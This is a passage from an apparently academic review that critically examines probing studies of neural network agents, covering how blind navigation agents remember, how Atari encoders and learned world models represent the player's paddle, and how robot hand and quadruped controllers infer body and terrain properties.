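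The clusters for turns are unsurprising, because the previous action is part of the input. The distinction between blocked and free forward moves is stronger evidence of learning. Free moves change the agent's position by 0.25 metres in any direction, so the changes form a circle, with the changes for fully blocked moves at its centre. No straight line separates a circle from its centre, even if the sine and cosine of the heading are added as inputs. A linear probe on the raw positions would therefore fail, so the network must have done some of the non-linear computation needed to separate the two kinds of move.

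Wijmans and colleagues compare the probe's 98% accuracy only with the 50% expected from guessing between two classes, which is too low a baseline if collisions are uncommon. They also report no control using an untrained network for this probe. A random LSTM is also non-linear and would probably retain some trace of the last position, so it is unclear how much of the 98% comes from training. They did not ablate the ten units, which would have shown whether the agent uses them to follow walls.

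Training barely made collisions easier to decode from the sighted agents that Dwivedi and colleagues studied. Encoding collisions is more useful to a blind agent, which has no other way to find a wall.

### How far back the agent's memory reaches

To find out how much history the agent uses, Wijmans and colleagues limited its memory to the last k observations. Before each move, they cleared the hidden state, replayed those k observations and let the agent choose an action. With k = 1, the agent almost never reached the goal, even though that observation contained its position, its heading and the goal. Performance kept improving until k reached about 1,000 steps, over which the agent travels 89.1 metres on average.

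This test puts the network in an unfamiliar situation. The shortened history looks like a journey that began somewhere else, and the agent might have behaved differently if it had really started there. Wijmans and colleagues therefore also trained agents with a fixed memory limit from the outset. These agents performed better than the original agent under the same limit. However, they did not match an agent with unlimited memory, even with 256 steps, the longest memory the researchers had the resources to train.

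Clearing the memory is an intervention, so these results show that the agent uses information from hundreds of steps ago, but they don't show what that information is. It could be the positions of walls, the places the agent has already tried, or simply which way it has been following the current wall.

### Moving one agent's memory into another

In a 1973 experiment by Emil Menzel, a person carried a chimpanzee around and showed it where food was hidden. Once free, the chimpanzee collected the food by shortcuts instead of retracing the person's route. Wijmans and colleagues designed a similar test. After an agent walks from a start S to a target T, they copy its final hidden state into a second agent, the recipient, which has to make the same journey. The recipient has the same architecture and sensors, and is trained by reinforcement learning to navigate with the memories it receives. This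 training does not alter the original agent.

The recipient's SPL was 85.0%, compared with 62.9% for the original agent, but the memory accounts for only part of that 22-point gap. Wijmans and colleagues also trained recipients that started with an empty memory, and others that received the memory of a random network moved along the original agent's path. These two controls performed about equally well, and the recipient with the trained memory beat both by 13 points in SPL and 4 points in success. The controls must therefore have had an SPL of about 72%, well above the original agent's, although they had no useful memory.

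Part of the difference arises because Wijmans and colleagues dropped the episodes in which the original agent never reaches T, since the recipient's task is undefined in them. The original agent scores zero on those episodes, so excluding them raises its SPL to 62.9 / 0.951, or about 66%. The remaining six points are harder to explain. The recipient starts with the heading that the original agent had on arrival, which might indicate the side from which the original agent approached the goal, although Wijmans and colleagues consider this heading uninformative about which way to set off. The 13-point improvement is the best estimate of the memory's value and is still substantial.

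The memory was equally useful for the return journey from T to S, so it cannot be just a list of actions to repeat in order. The recipients also left out detours. Wijmans and colleagues labelled 216 episodes by hand and found that 62% contained at least one excursion, a part of the path that roughly forms a loop. The average excursion took 101 steps and covered 8.23 metres.

To measure how much of the original agent's detours the recipient avoided, they took the average distance from points on the original path to the nearest point on the recipient's path, then subtracted the same average in the other direction. Suppose the original agent walks 10 metres along a corridor, with a detour 4 metres into a side room and 4 metres back, and the recipient walks only the corridor. The 8 metres of detour are on average 2 metres from the recipient's path, and the rest of the original path is on it,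 so the first average is 8 × 2 / 18, or 0.89 metres. The second average is zero because the recipient never leaves the original path, so the difference is 0.89 metres. In the experiment, the difference was 0.52 for recipients with the trained memory, compared with 0.21 for the empty memory and 0.23 for the untrained one.

Wijmans and colleagues also conclude that the memory contains inferences about places the original agent never visited. In episodes where the original path was inefficient, the recipient was on average 0.32 metres from the nearest point on that path, or 0.55 metres on the return journey. These distances are about one or two forward steps, which suggests that the recipient was cutting corners more than crossing unexplored rooms. Wijmans and colleagues give no such figures for the control recipients, which would also have strayed somewhat from the original path.

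In a harder version, the recipient received only the transplanted memory and its own last action, with no position or heading. It had to track its position by adding up its movements and allowing for collisions it couldn't feel. It often succeeded on journeys of up to 5 metres. The return journey was easier, because the recipient could make progress just by turning round and walking forward. The reward for this version included an extra signal for turning the right way. The results show that the memory can guide a short journey without a position sensor, but not how much better it is than an empty one, because they cover only recipients with the trained memory.

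The transplant works like a probe that outputs a path instead of a label. It shows that the hidden state contains the information and that a network of the same kind can learn to use it. Only the memory-length test addresses whether the original agent uses the same information in the same way.

### Past positions, detours and future positions

Wijmans and colleagues next trained MLP decoders to recover where the agent had been k steps earlier. The estimate was ŝ(t−k) = s(t) + f_k(h, c), where s(t) is the agent's true current position, h and c are the two parts of the hidden state, and f_k is the decoder. The simulator supplies s(t), so the decoder's accuracy depends on recovering the displacement between the two positions rather than the current position, which the agent's sensor already provides.

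For positions 100 steps in the past, the decoder's average error was 1.0 metre, compared with 3.2 metres for a control decoder that received the hidden state from a different episode. The relative errors, which divide the error by the true displacement, were 0.55 and 1.0. Always guessing that the agent had not moved would also score exactly 1.0. The control shows that the decoder relies on the hidden state from the same episode, but an untrained network might also have retained some of the path.

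The decoders did worse on positions that were part of an excursion, and Wijmans and colleagues conclude that the agent forgets its detours. Their measure may exaggerate the effect because it divides the error by the agent's distance. An error of 1 metre counts as 0.1 when the agent was 10 metres away and as 0.5 when it was 2 metres away. Loops bring the agent back to where it has been, so they tend to produce small displacements and high relative errors. A decoder that has learned typical paths will also tend to predict a fairly direct route when it is uncertain, and that prediction is wrong for excursions.

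The transplant results are consistent with the agent forgetting, but they do not show that it does, because a recipient with a complete record of a dead end would also avoid it.

The future was much harder to decode. Ten steps ahead, the decoders beat the control in both absolute and relative error. Further ahead, their absolute error was about the same as the control's and their relative error was worse. The decoders erred most when the agent was about to turn back. Wijmans and colleagues point out that an agent trained to arrive quickly would not take a path if it knew it would have to backtrack.

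Even the result for ten steps is weak evidence of a plan, because the agent covers at most 2.5 metres in that time, and its heading, its goal and the wall it is following already suggest where it will go. A decoder trained on the current observation would be a better baseline than one given the hidden state from another episode. The blind agent's hidden state contains a good deal of information about its past path, but little that we can identify as a decision about where to go next.

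### Decoding the layout

Wijmans and colleagues also trained a decoder to draw a floor plan from the agent's final hidden state. It labelled each cell of a 96×96 grid as free or blocked, but only within 2.5 metres of somewhere the agent had been. They scored the result by intersection over union (IoU), which divides the area both maps cover by the area at least one covers. If the real and decoded maps each have 100 free cells and share 49 of them, the IoU is 49 / 151, or about 32%.

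Maps decoded from the blind agent's memory had an average IoU of 32.5%, compared with 12.5% for maps decoded from an untrained network moved along the same path. When the agent had walked close to one wall, the decoder often added a parallel wall that the agent had never touched, as if the agent were in a corridor. Wijmans and colleagues accept that such predictions require both the agent's memory and the decoder's general knowledge of how houses are built.

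The researchers repeated the analysis on an agent with a depth camera and got mixed results. They could not run the transplant test on this agent because it already navigated almost perfectly, so a recipient had no room to improve.

| Agent and measure | Trained network | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Blind, IoU | 32.5% | 12.5% |
| Depth camera, IoU | 40.1% | 42.9% |
| Depth camera, balanced accuracy | 61.8% | 53.1% |

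Balanced accuracy is the average of the decoder's accuracies on free and blocked cells, so guessing gives 50%. The untrained network with the depth camera scored only 53.1%, yet it had the highest IoU in the table. A simple guess could produce this combination. If 43% of cells are free, a decoder that labels every cell as free gets an IoU of 43% for free space and a balanced accuracy of 50%.

This also makes the blind agent's result harder to interpret. If its IoU also measures free space, some of the gap between 32.5% and 12.5% may reflect how readily each decoder labels a cell as free. Wijmans and colleagues do not give balanced accuracy for the blind agent, which would have shown whether this is so. The blind agent's 32.5% is also not directly comparable with the sighted agent's 40.1%, because the two tests used different buildings.

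### A map or a record of travel

In a news item from Georgia Tech (2023), Wijmans said of the experiment that "the result was mapping". His paper uses "map" for any spatial representation that supports behaviour such as taking shortcuts. It acknowledges that this definition requires less than the cognitive map that the neuroscientists John O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel described, which would let an agent reach a goal from any starting place without being told where that place is. The paper also does not claim to establish how the network stores its spatial information.

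A blind agent's only evidence about the layout of a particular house is its past positions and collisions. Places it has stood in are free, and a collision means there is an obstacle just ahead. A decoder trained on hundreds of houses could turn a full list of these positions and collisions into a plausible floor plan, even if the agent had never built one.

A short list of waypoints along the route, with most detours left out, would explain nearly all of the results. The recipient could follow the waypoints in either direction, and walking straight between them would cut corners by a few tens of centimetres. A decoder could recover past positions from the list and draw free space around them, which it would need to do only within 2.5 metres of the route. The same ambiguity affects the maze agent that Li and Liu studied.

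The untrained-network control does not show whether the agent built a map or only stored information about its journey from which the decoder could produce one. The random network evidently kept little usable information about the journey, so the trained network's better result shows only that training improved what was stored. A better control would train the same decoder on the list of past positions and collisions. If the resulting maps were equally good, there would be no need to assume that the agent had built one.

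Another test would have two agents visit the same places in different orders and finish in the same spot. A stored layout should be nearly the same in both agents, whereas a record of travel should differ. An intervention could also change the hidden state so that the decoded map shows a wall across a doorway. If the layout is separable from the agent's past path, decoded past positions should stay the same, and the agent should take another route as if the doorway were blocked.

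Until someone runs such a test, the blind agent does not count as having an explicit split. Its sensor gives its current position, and its hidden state contains information about the house, which the agent seems to use. But nobody has shown that this information is separate from the agent's record of its own movements.

### Sighted agents and later work

Wijmans and colleagues conjecture that an agent develops a map only when its task has no trivial solution, and that a camera makes a trivial solution possible. A sighted agent may also keep something sparser than a floor plan, such as a graph of connected places, and rely on its camera for the details.

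*Learning with a Mole* (2023) turns this conjecture into a training method. A blind auxiliary agent has to navigate using only the memory built by a sighted agent, so training favours memory that is useful for navigation. Maps decoded from this memory overlapped less with the true floor plan than maps decoded from an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent (IoU of 19.8% against 31.0%), but they were better for planning routes. A map can get much of the floor area wrong and still have the doorways in the right places, so overlap with the floor plan is a poor measure of what an agent needs to know.

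*Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents* (Janny, Poirier and colleagues, 2025) studied a sighted agent on a physical robot. The researchers decoded the free space in a 3×3 metre area around the robot and its future pose, but found no evidence of correct long-term plans. The decoded area is small and some of it may have been in view, so this result is compatible with the failure to decode whole floor plans from the agent with a depth camera. The robot's short planning horizon also resembles the blind agent's.

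An agent's own position is worth probing for when no sensor reports it. *Investigating Navigation Strategies in the Morris Water Maze through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Borisyuk, 2023) simulates a square pool in which an agent must find an invisible platform. The agent has 12 lines of sight, each reporting the colour and distance of the wall it meets. Liu and Borisyuk ran trained agents from 216 starting points and averaged each unit's activity by location and by heading. Some units resembled the place cells and head-direction cells of mouse brains, which respond to particular locations and headings. Agents with more direction-sensitive units went straight to the platform more often, but the relationship was weaker for location-sensitive units.

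These are correlations, and the platform was always in the same corner, so a unit that seems to respond to the agent's location might equally be responding to the agent's distance and direction from the platform. The corridor with a fixed goal has the same ambiguity.

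## Atari networks: the player's paddle and the rest of the screen

An Atari network takes a picture of the whole screen as input. In Pong, the player's and opponent's paddles are both small blocks of pixels in that picture. The blind navigation agent received its own position from a dedicated sensor, but nothing in a single Pong frame identifies one paddle as the player's. A network could locate both paddles without distinguishing the one it controls. Probes of Atari networks have mostly measured how well the networks locate objects.

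### Labels from the game's memory

An Atari 2600 console stores the state of a game in 128 bytes of memory. Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, used commented source code to work out what the important bytes mean in 22 games. Their tool, the Atari Annotated RAM Interface, reads these bytes at every frame and returns about 300 named variables across the games, in five categories:

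- **Agent location:** the screen coordinates of any sprite (a movable figure) that the player's actions control.
- **Small objects:** the coordinates of balls and missiles.
- **Other objects:** the coordinates of all other sprites, such as the ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man.
- **Score and display:** the score, clock, remaining lives and similar counters.
- **Miscellaneous:** everything else, such as which bricks remain in Breakout.

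Pong has six labels: one coordinate for each paddle, two for the ball, and the two scores.

The categories only roughly match the division between own state and environment state. For example, the direction Ms. Pac-Man is facing is part of the player's own state, but it counts as miscellaneous. The people who read the source code also chose the label "agent", and the probe can predict a coordinate of the sprite with that label whether or not the network represents it as the controlled one.

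### Image encoders trained without reward

The main results from 2019 concern separately trained image encoders, not policies trained by reward. Anand and colleagues trained each encoder on game frames, froze it, and probed its 256 outputs. Their own method, ST-DIM, trains an encoder to identify which of several frames came directly after the current one, using both small patches of the screen and the whole picture. It does not use rewards or the player's actions.

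Each byte has 256 possible values, so each probe was a linear classifier with 256 classes. Anand and colleagues fitted the probes on 35,000 frames and tested them on 10,000 others. They left out variables that hardly varied. F1 gives no credit for near misses, so a probe that always placed the paddle one pixel too far left would have an F1 of zero, even though its R² would be close to 1.

They collected frames from two players. One chose its actions at random, and the other was a policy trained with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm), with some random actions mixed in. Each cell below gives the average F1 for the random player's frames, then for the trained player's:

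| Category | Untrained encoder | ST-DIM | Encoder trained on the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent location | 0.31 / 0.34 | 0.58 / 0.54 | 0.81 / 0.83 |
| Small objects | 0.19 / 0.13 | 0.51 / 0.41 | 0.66 / 0.65 |
| Other objects | 0.50 / 0.47 | 0.69 / 0.61 | 0.80 / 0.74 |
| Score and display | 0.58 / 0.44 | 0.87 / 0.80 | 0.91 / 0.90 |
| Miscellaneous | 0.59 / 0.53 | 0.75 / 0.67 | 0.83 / 0.83 |

ST-DIM located the player's sprite less accurately than other large sprites, but this comparison is loose because the categories average over different sets of games. Boxing allows a closer comparison because it has a single opponent. There, ST-DIM scored 0.56 and 0.37 for the player's horizontal and vertical positions, and 0.51 and 0.38 for the opponent's. We should expect such similar scores from an encoder that has no information about who controls which boxer.

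Most scores were lower on the trained player's frames. A skilled player probably reaches more varied situations, which makes exact values harder to predict. Guessing each variable's most common value also did worse on these frames, with an average F1 of 0.11 instead of 0.14. Neither dataset is clearly the better test, though, because a skilled player also keeps its paddle close to the ball's path, so a probe for one position can partly rely on the other.

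*Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Partially Observable Atari Games* (Meng, Goodwin and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment on a random player's frames with 40% of each picture hidden behind noise. Encoders trained on similarly masked frames kept about 90% of the full-view F1 for the player's sprite (0.52 against 0.58), and about the same share for small objects and other sprites, so the player's sprite again had no special status.

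### Policies trained with reward

In an appendix, Anand and colleagues made a first attempt at probing the PPO policies themselves. The policies' average F1 was 0.27, lower than the 0.38 of an untrained network. The Pong policy had an average score of 21, meaning it won every point, yet its F1 was 0.09, compared with 0.10 for the untrained network.

A policy that never loses a point must be responding to the ball, perhaps indirectly. It may store the distance between its paddle and where the ball will arrive, in which case probes for the separate positions would do badly, as they did in the corridor. The strict scoring could also explain the low probe scores. Anand and colleagues call these results preliminary and report them by game but not by category, so we cannot compare the paddle with the ball.

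The policy may not rely on the ball directly. In Pong, the opponent's paddle constantly follows the ball, so its height indicates the ball's height. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) made the opponent invisible while it kept playing, and deep reinforcement-learning agents that had scored highly then failed to catch the ball. A probe for the ball's height could therefore succeed on a network that encodes only the opponent's paddle.

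Maps of which pixels matter to these agents had suggested sensible reasons for their moves. Earlier work used similar maps. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) found that the regions that most affected a Breakout policy came to include the ball and the paddle during training. In *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (2019), the agents usually attended to the player's character, but also to enemies, power-ups and the score. These maps show that both the player's sprite and other objects matter to the policy.

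A successful policy may also have too few active units to represent each variable separately. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an expert Pong policy with only three active units in the layer after the image-processing layers. Three units are too few to give the paddle's height, the ball's two coordinates and the ball's velocity one each, so that layer must combine some of these variables or omit them.

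Ablating one of the three units cut the score from 19.4 to 7.4, although that unit alone barely distinguished one action from another. The paper attributes the drop to the unit's role in estimating future reward. But a PPO agent does not use this estimate to choose its moves during play, so the unit probably influenced the agent's moves in combination with the other two.

### Two learned simulators

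In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) used the same memory labels to probe two learned simulators, IRIS and DIAMOND, on Breakout and Pong. A learned simulator, or world model, predicts the next frame from recent frames and the player's actions. A separate policy can then train inside it.

IRIS converts each 64×64 frame into a 4×4 grid of tokens, each chosen from 512 learned codes. A ten-layer transformer then predicts the next tokens. DIAMOND generates each new frame by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps. Its network compresses the image through a narrow middle layer, the bottleneck, then expands it again, while skip connections carry detail around the bottleneck.

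Zhang fitted linear and MLP probes to 10,000 frames per game. These are the R² values for Breakout, taken from the best layer of each simulator:

| What the probe reads | Paddle | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 0.999 | −1.31 | −0.48 |
| Untrained model | −1.14 | −1.21 | −1.22 |
| IRIS, linear probe | 0.999 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| IRIS, MLP probe | 0.999 | 0.91 | 0.59 |
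| DIAMOND, linear probe | 1.000 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| DIAMOND, MLP probe | 0.999 | 0.91 | 0.63 |

The MLP probes improved on the linear ones by at most 0.06 in R² for IRIS, and Zhang concludes that the representations are approximately linear. Zhang's summary gives 0.06 as the maximum for both simulators, but the gap for DIAMOND was 0.10 for the ball's horizontal position. In one of DIAMOND's later layers, an MLP scored 0.91 for this variable, compared with −0.27 for a linear probe. In Pong, linear probes predicted the ball's position much more accurately, with an R² of 0.97 for IRIS and 0.98 for DIAMOND, and MLPs improved on them by at most 0.03.

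A negative R² means that a probe predicts worse than guessing the mean. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored about −0.5 but would have scored about zero without overfitting, so the linear probes were prone to overfitting. The score of −1.31 for the ball therefore does not mean that the pixels lack its position. The untrained model's score for the paddle is also surprisingly low, given how easy the paddle is to read from the pixels.

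### Why the paddle is easier to decode than the ball

The simulators' inputs may explain the scores. The simulator receives the player's actions, which control the paddle, but it has to track the ball, which moves by itself. If this is the explanation, the paddle's near-perfect R² might be a sign that the simulator treats the controlled object differently.

However, a linear probe on the raw pixels scores 0.999 for the paddle without any information about actions. The Breakout paddle slides along a single row, so a weighted sum of the pixels in that row can locate it. For the ball's horizontal position, the IRIS encoder, which turns single frames into tokens, already gives an R² of 0.83, and the transformer raises this only to 0.85. The ball scores higher in Pong, although the simulators have to track it in both games, which also suggests that the scores depend partly on how easy an object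 is to read from the screen. Zhang suggests that Pong is easier because its screen has no bricks and fewer objects.

The difference between paddle and ball in Breakout therefore seems to reflect how easy each is to find in the picture. Pong allows a fairer comparison, because it has two paddles and the agent's actions move only one of them. Zhang probed both paddles but reports numerical scores only for the ball. Probing for positions one step ahead would also be more informative, because the simulator would then need the action to place the player's paddle.

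### Interventions on IRIS

To test whether IRIS uses what the probes found in Breakout, Zhang shifted the activations of one transformer layer along each probe's weight vector. Zhang then measured how much the predicted tokens changed, using the KL divergence between the original and altered predictions. The divergence had a correlation of 0.97 with the size of the shift for the paddle and for both coordinates of the ball. Zhang takes this as evidence that IRIS uses these directions.

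Almost any direction would produce a correlation this high. For small shifts, the KL divergence grows with the square of the shift as long as the direction affects the output, and the correlation between a number and its square is already 0.96 to 0.97 over evenly spaced values starting from zero. Shifts in random directions would have been a useful control. The measure also doesn't show what changed in the predicted frame. If IRIS uses the paddle direction to represent position, then shifting the activations rightward along it should make the predicted paddle appear further right.

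The largest paddle shift changed the predictions about 16 times as much as a ball shift of the same size, and Zhang suggests that IRIS relies more on the paddle. But shifts of equal size in the activations can correspond to very different distances on the screen, so the comparison needs to use shifts that are equal in pixels.

Zhang also examined the transformer's 40 attention heads, which determine how much each token draws on the others. Each head concentrated on the equivalent of about three to six tokens, and the four most selective heads attended most to different parts of the screen. The attention maps cover only the 16 picture tokens, so they can't show whether any head links the player's action to the tokens showing the paddle, which would be more relevant to the question of control.

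Finally, Zhang ablated the picture tokens one at a time, replacing each with zeros, an average or a random code. All three methods ranked the tokens in nearly the same order. The most important token covered part of the score and bricks, and removing it changed about half of the predicted tokens. Each token covers 16×16 pixels, so when the paddle and the ball are close together, which is when their relationship matters most, they share a token and the ablations cannot separate them.

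### Locating a paddle and marking it as one's own

De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues describe a minimal self as a representation of one's body at a place and time, plus a tag that identifies this body as the one taking the actions. Anand, Meng and Zhang tested for the location but not the tag, so the networks may treat the paddle as just another object.

Probing an agent trained on ordinary Pong cannot show whether it tags one paddle as its own, because the player always controls the paddle on the right. "The right-hand paddle" and "my paddle" always refer to the same object, and a policy can have that connection built into its weights. A probe for which paddle the agent controls has nothing to predict, because the answer never varies.

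A suitable test would use two identical paddles and choose at random, in each episode, which one the agent controls. The other could move up or down at random. After one move, an ideal observer that knew the agent's actions would identify the controlled paddle 75% of the time, because half the time the other paddle moves in the opposite direction, and otherwise the observer has to guess. After five moves, the figure is 98%. If a network trained on this game tracks which paddle is its own, a probe of the network should become more accurate similarly, while a probe given only the current frame should stay at 50%.

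An intervention could then swap which paddle is decoded as the player's while leaving both decoded positions unchanged. A policy that uses this identity tag should start steering as if it controlled the other paddle, and a simulator that uses it should predict that "up" will move the other paddle. The simulator isn't playing, though, so its tag would mark whichever paddle responds to the action input.

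De Freitas and colleagues ran a behavioural version of this test in *Self-orienting in human and machine learning* (2023). Players of simple video games had to work out which of several candidates they controlled. The 124 human players were nearly optimal, while well-known deep reinforcement-learning algorithms fell far short. Because the study measured behaviour, it does not show whether the algorithms' networks lacked a tag or failed to use one.

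Some recent language-based agents can solve a similar problem. *Reason to Play* (2026) describes a reasoning model that began a game without knowing which coloured object it controlled. It listed candidates, moved up, and concluded from the result that it controlled the dark blue object. This evidence comes from the model's written reasoning, not its activations. In *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2026), agents built on vision-language models had to identify themselves with the help of a mirror. They succeeded only partially, and results varied greatly between models.

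Researchers can also train a network specifically to find what the player controls, much as some train networks to separate a robot from its scene. *Contingency-Aware Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2018) trains a network to infer the player's action from two consecutive frames, with an attention mask that selects the parts of the screen used for the inference. In Freeway, where the player moves a chicken across a road, only the chicken's movement reveals the action, so training favours a mask that selects the chicken and ignores the cars.

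Choi and colleagues used the selected location to reward an agent for visiting new places. This raised its score in Montezuma's Revenge from 13 to 6,635, about the same as the 6,600 scored by a comparison agent with access to the game's memory. Although the training signal depends on control, the network computes its mask from the current frame alone. It can learn what the controlled sprite looks like or where it usually is, but if there were two identical paddles and control were assigned at random, the frame would not show which one the agent controlled.

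## Body state in simulated animals, robot hands and robot arms

Sensors usually measure a robot's joint angles, speed or fingertip positions at every step, so it rarely has to find its own body on a screen. As with the blind navigation agent, probes are more informative when they target facts that no sensor measures and that the robot can learn only by moving and touching things.

Some of these facts are about the body, such as a motor's strength or whether a joint has jammed, and others are about the world, such as an object's size or the height of the next step. The table gives examples for the two robots that researchers have studied most closely in this way, a hand that turns objects and a four-legged robot that walks without cameras.

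| | Robot hand | Walking robot |
|---|---|---|
| Body state given as input | fingertip positions | joint angles and velocities; speed and orientation of the trunk |
| Properties of the body that the network must infer | joint angles, joint damping, motor strength, a jammed joint | the weight of a payload |
| Properties of the world inferred through the body | size and mass of the object, gravity | height and slope of the ground, friction, outside pushes |

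The probes of both robots targeted the last row, so they say little about whether the networks represent the body's own properties.

### What a robot hand remembers about an object

*Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, 2018) describes a policy trained with reinforcement learning to turn a block in a five-fingered hand to a target orientation. The researchers trained the policy in simulation, then ran it on a physical hand. At each step, it received the positions of the five fingertips and the block, along with the rotation still needed. The researchers withheld the joint angles because the hand's joint sensors were noisy and hard to calibrate.

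The physics varied at random between simulated episodes. The block's dimensions changed by up to 5%, the masses of the block and of the hand's parts by up to 50%, and friction, joint damping and motor strength also varied. Each value stayed fixed for the whole episode, so a network with memory could infer it early and use it later. The policy had an LSTM for this purpose. On the physical hand, it made a median of 13 rotations in a row, compared with 3.5 for a policy without memory.

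After five seconds of handling the block, the LSTM's hidden state predicted whether the block was larger or smaller than average in 80% of cases. Andrychowicz and colleagues report no control for this result, and one is needed because the block's size can almost be read from the input. When a fingertip rests on the middle of a face, its distance from the block's centre depends directly on the block's width. For a block 5 cm wide, a 5% change in width moves the fingertip by 1.25 mm. An untrained LSTM that received the same positions might retain a trace of that difference.

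A second OpenAI project, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), probed the memory in more detail. The researchers again trained the policies by reinforcement learning, but widened the range of simulated physics as the policies improved. Each probe, a network with 64 hidden units, classified one parameter as above or below average. The four parameters were the cube's size, its mass, gravity and the length of the simulator's time step.

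At the first step, the probes did little better than guessing. As the hand worked, accuracy for the cube's size rose above 80%, while accuracy for its mass stayed between 50 and 60%. The researchers suggest that mass matters less than size when turning a cube's faces. The policy for the plain block retained more information about mass, possibly because it tossed the block to turn it.

The near-chance score at the start shows that the information arrived during the episode, but an untrained LSTM would also start at chance and might improve as the fingers touched the cube. A comparison of four block-turning policies gives some evidence that training mattered. The probe's accuracy for block size rose from 68% to 75%, 79% and 83% as the physics used in training became more varied. But the policies trained on more varied physics also trained for longer, and they probably handled the block differently,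 which would change the contacts that the hidden state could record.

A finer probe divided cube sizes into eight ranges, which gives 3 bits of uncertainty if all eight are equally likely. The probe's uncertainty fell by about 0.9 bits within five seconds and levelled off near 2 bits, equivalent to four equally likely ranges. The researchers conclude that the policy stores only as much information as it needs. But they fitted this probe to hidden states from 4.8 seconds into the episode, so it could easily miss information that the network stored later or in a different form.

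None of the four parameters describes the hand. Joint angles would be a natural addition, because they are available in the simulator but not given to the policy. The hand has 24 joint angles, and the 15 numbers that give the five fingertip positions generally cannot determine them all. To track its joints, a policy would have to combine information from several steps.

### Adapting to a broken joint

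The closest evidence about the hand's own properties is behavioural. The OpenAI researchers ran 10,000 simulated trials in which the policy flipped the cube up to 50 times. After the tenth and thirtieth flips, they erased the policy's hidden state, changed the physics or disabled a random joint.

Without any disturbance, the average time per flip fell by about 1.6 seconds, to roughly 4 seconds. Erasing the hidden state slowed the next flip, after which the policy sped up again. The policy therefore uses its memory, but this test doesn't show which stored information it relies on.

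Disabling a joint raised the failure rate, which then gradually declined. Part of that decline may reflect selection, because trials with the most damaging breaks end early and leave the easier ones. The researchers avoided this problem when measuring time per flip by averaging only over trials that reached 50 flips. When a joint was broken from the outset, flips in these trials kept getting faster over the whole run. With an intact hand, flips also get faster as the policy adapts to the cube, but the times levelled off sooner, so the policy seems to adapt to the broken joint too.

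The hidden state might record that a particular joint no longer moves, or only that one way of turning the cube has stopped working. The first is a fact about the body alone, while the second also depends on the cube. Experimenters could train a probe to identify which of the 20 driven joints had failed, where chance accuracy would be 5%. If the probe still worked after they replaced the cube with another object, the hidden state would contain information about the hand that did not depend on the cube.

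### A quadruped that feels the ground

The controller of the walking robot ANYmal, by contrast, receives the robot's joint angles directly but no description of the terrain. Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, trained this controller in two stages. They first trained a teacher with reinforcement learning, giving it ground-truth data about the terrain and the forces on the robot, including the height of the ground at nine points around each foot, the contact forces, the friction and any outside push. The teacher compressed these data into a short vector, l̄, and used it to choose an action, ā.

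They then trained a student to imitate the teacher. The student receives only the last two seconds of readings about the robot's own movement and uses them to compute its own vector l and action a. Training minimises (ā − a)² + (l̄ − l)², so the student learns to match both the teacher's action ā and the teacher's vector l̄, which describes the terrain.

The student is therefore a comparison for policies trained by reward, although its training target already contains the kind of information that Lee and colleagues later decoded. They froze the student and trained a decoder to recover the height and slope of the ground, whether each foot was in contact, and how uncertain its estimates were. In snapshots of the robot climbing a step, the estimated height of the ground ahead rose and became less certain when the left front foot hit the step. The decoder also identified the step's vertical face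 as a surface the foot had hit. Like the collision units in the blind navigation agent, this information comes from a movement that did not go as commanded.

The snapshots do not give an average accuracy. Some of the decoding also requires only simple geometry, because when a foot is on the ground, the robot's joint angles, leg lengths and orientation determine how far the ground is below its body. Training a decoder directly on the two seconds of readings would show how much the student's network adds.

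The student uses its recent history. Versions with two seconds of memory climbed higher steps than versions with 20 milliseconds, and they drifted 35.5% less when pushed sideways with a force of 50 newtons. After hitting a step, the left front foot rose as high as 22.5 cm, compared with 12.9 cm on flat ground. More than a second after the collision, the foot's height command was still sensitive to the leg's joint readings from the moment of impact.

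Lee and colleagues see the decoding as strong evidence that the policy builds a representation of its environment and uses it to make decisions. This would explain the behaviour, but so would a learned reflex to step higher when a foot is trapped, without any estimate of the ground's height. To test which explanation is right, an experimenter could raise the decoded ground height in the activations without changing the joint readings. If the policy uses that height, the robot should lift its feet higher on flat ground.

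### Movement and strategy in a virtual rodent

In *Deep neuroethology of a virtual rodent*, Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues (2019) trained a model to control a simulated rodent in four tasks, then used methods from neuroscience to compare the activity of the model's layers with the rodent's behaviour. They found one class of representations that encoded strategies specific to each task, and another that encoded body movements in the same way across tasks.

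Both classes describe the rodent's behaviour, so they divide its own state rather than separate the animal from its surroundings. The second class is still relevant to that separation, because if a probe for body movement fitted in one task also works in another, the representation probably does not depend on the layout of a particular task. But body movements are often close to the input, so the probe should also beat one trained on the sensor readings.

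### Separating causes in the body from causes in the world

Even with a probe that passes these controls, researchers can mistake a property of the world for a property of the body, because the two often have the same effects. Lee and colleagues strapped a 10 kg load, 22.7% of the robot's weight, to ANYmal. The load had never appeared in training, but the robot still climbed steps of up to 13.4 cm. While the robot stands still, such a load presses down with a force of 98 newtons. A person pushing down equally hard on the same spot would produce the same joint readings.

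A network could distinguish a heavier body from a steady outside force only if its recent history included some acceleration. If the robot accelerates upward at 2 m/s², its legs have to supply another 20 newtons for a 10 kg load, but nothing extra for a steady push. Similarly, a weak motor and a heavy object both make a finger move less than commanded, but the weak motor still does so when the hand is empty.

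Friction is harder to attribute to the hand or the cube, because the slip between them depends on both surfaces. If the hand touches only one cube during an episode, nothing in that episode can show whether the fingertips or the cube is slippery. OpenAI's researchers changed the friction of the physical hand by putting a rubber glove on it, and the policy could still turn the cube. They did not make an equivalent change to the cube's surface, and the policy might have responded to both changes in the same way.

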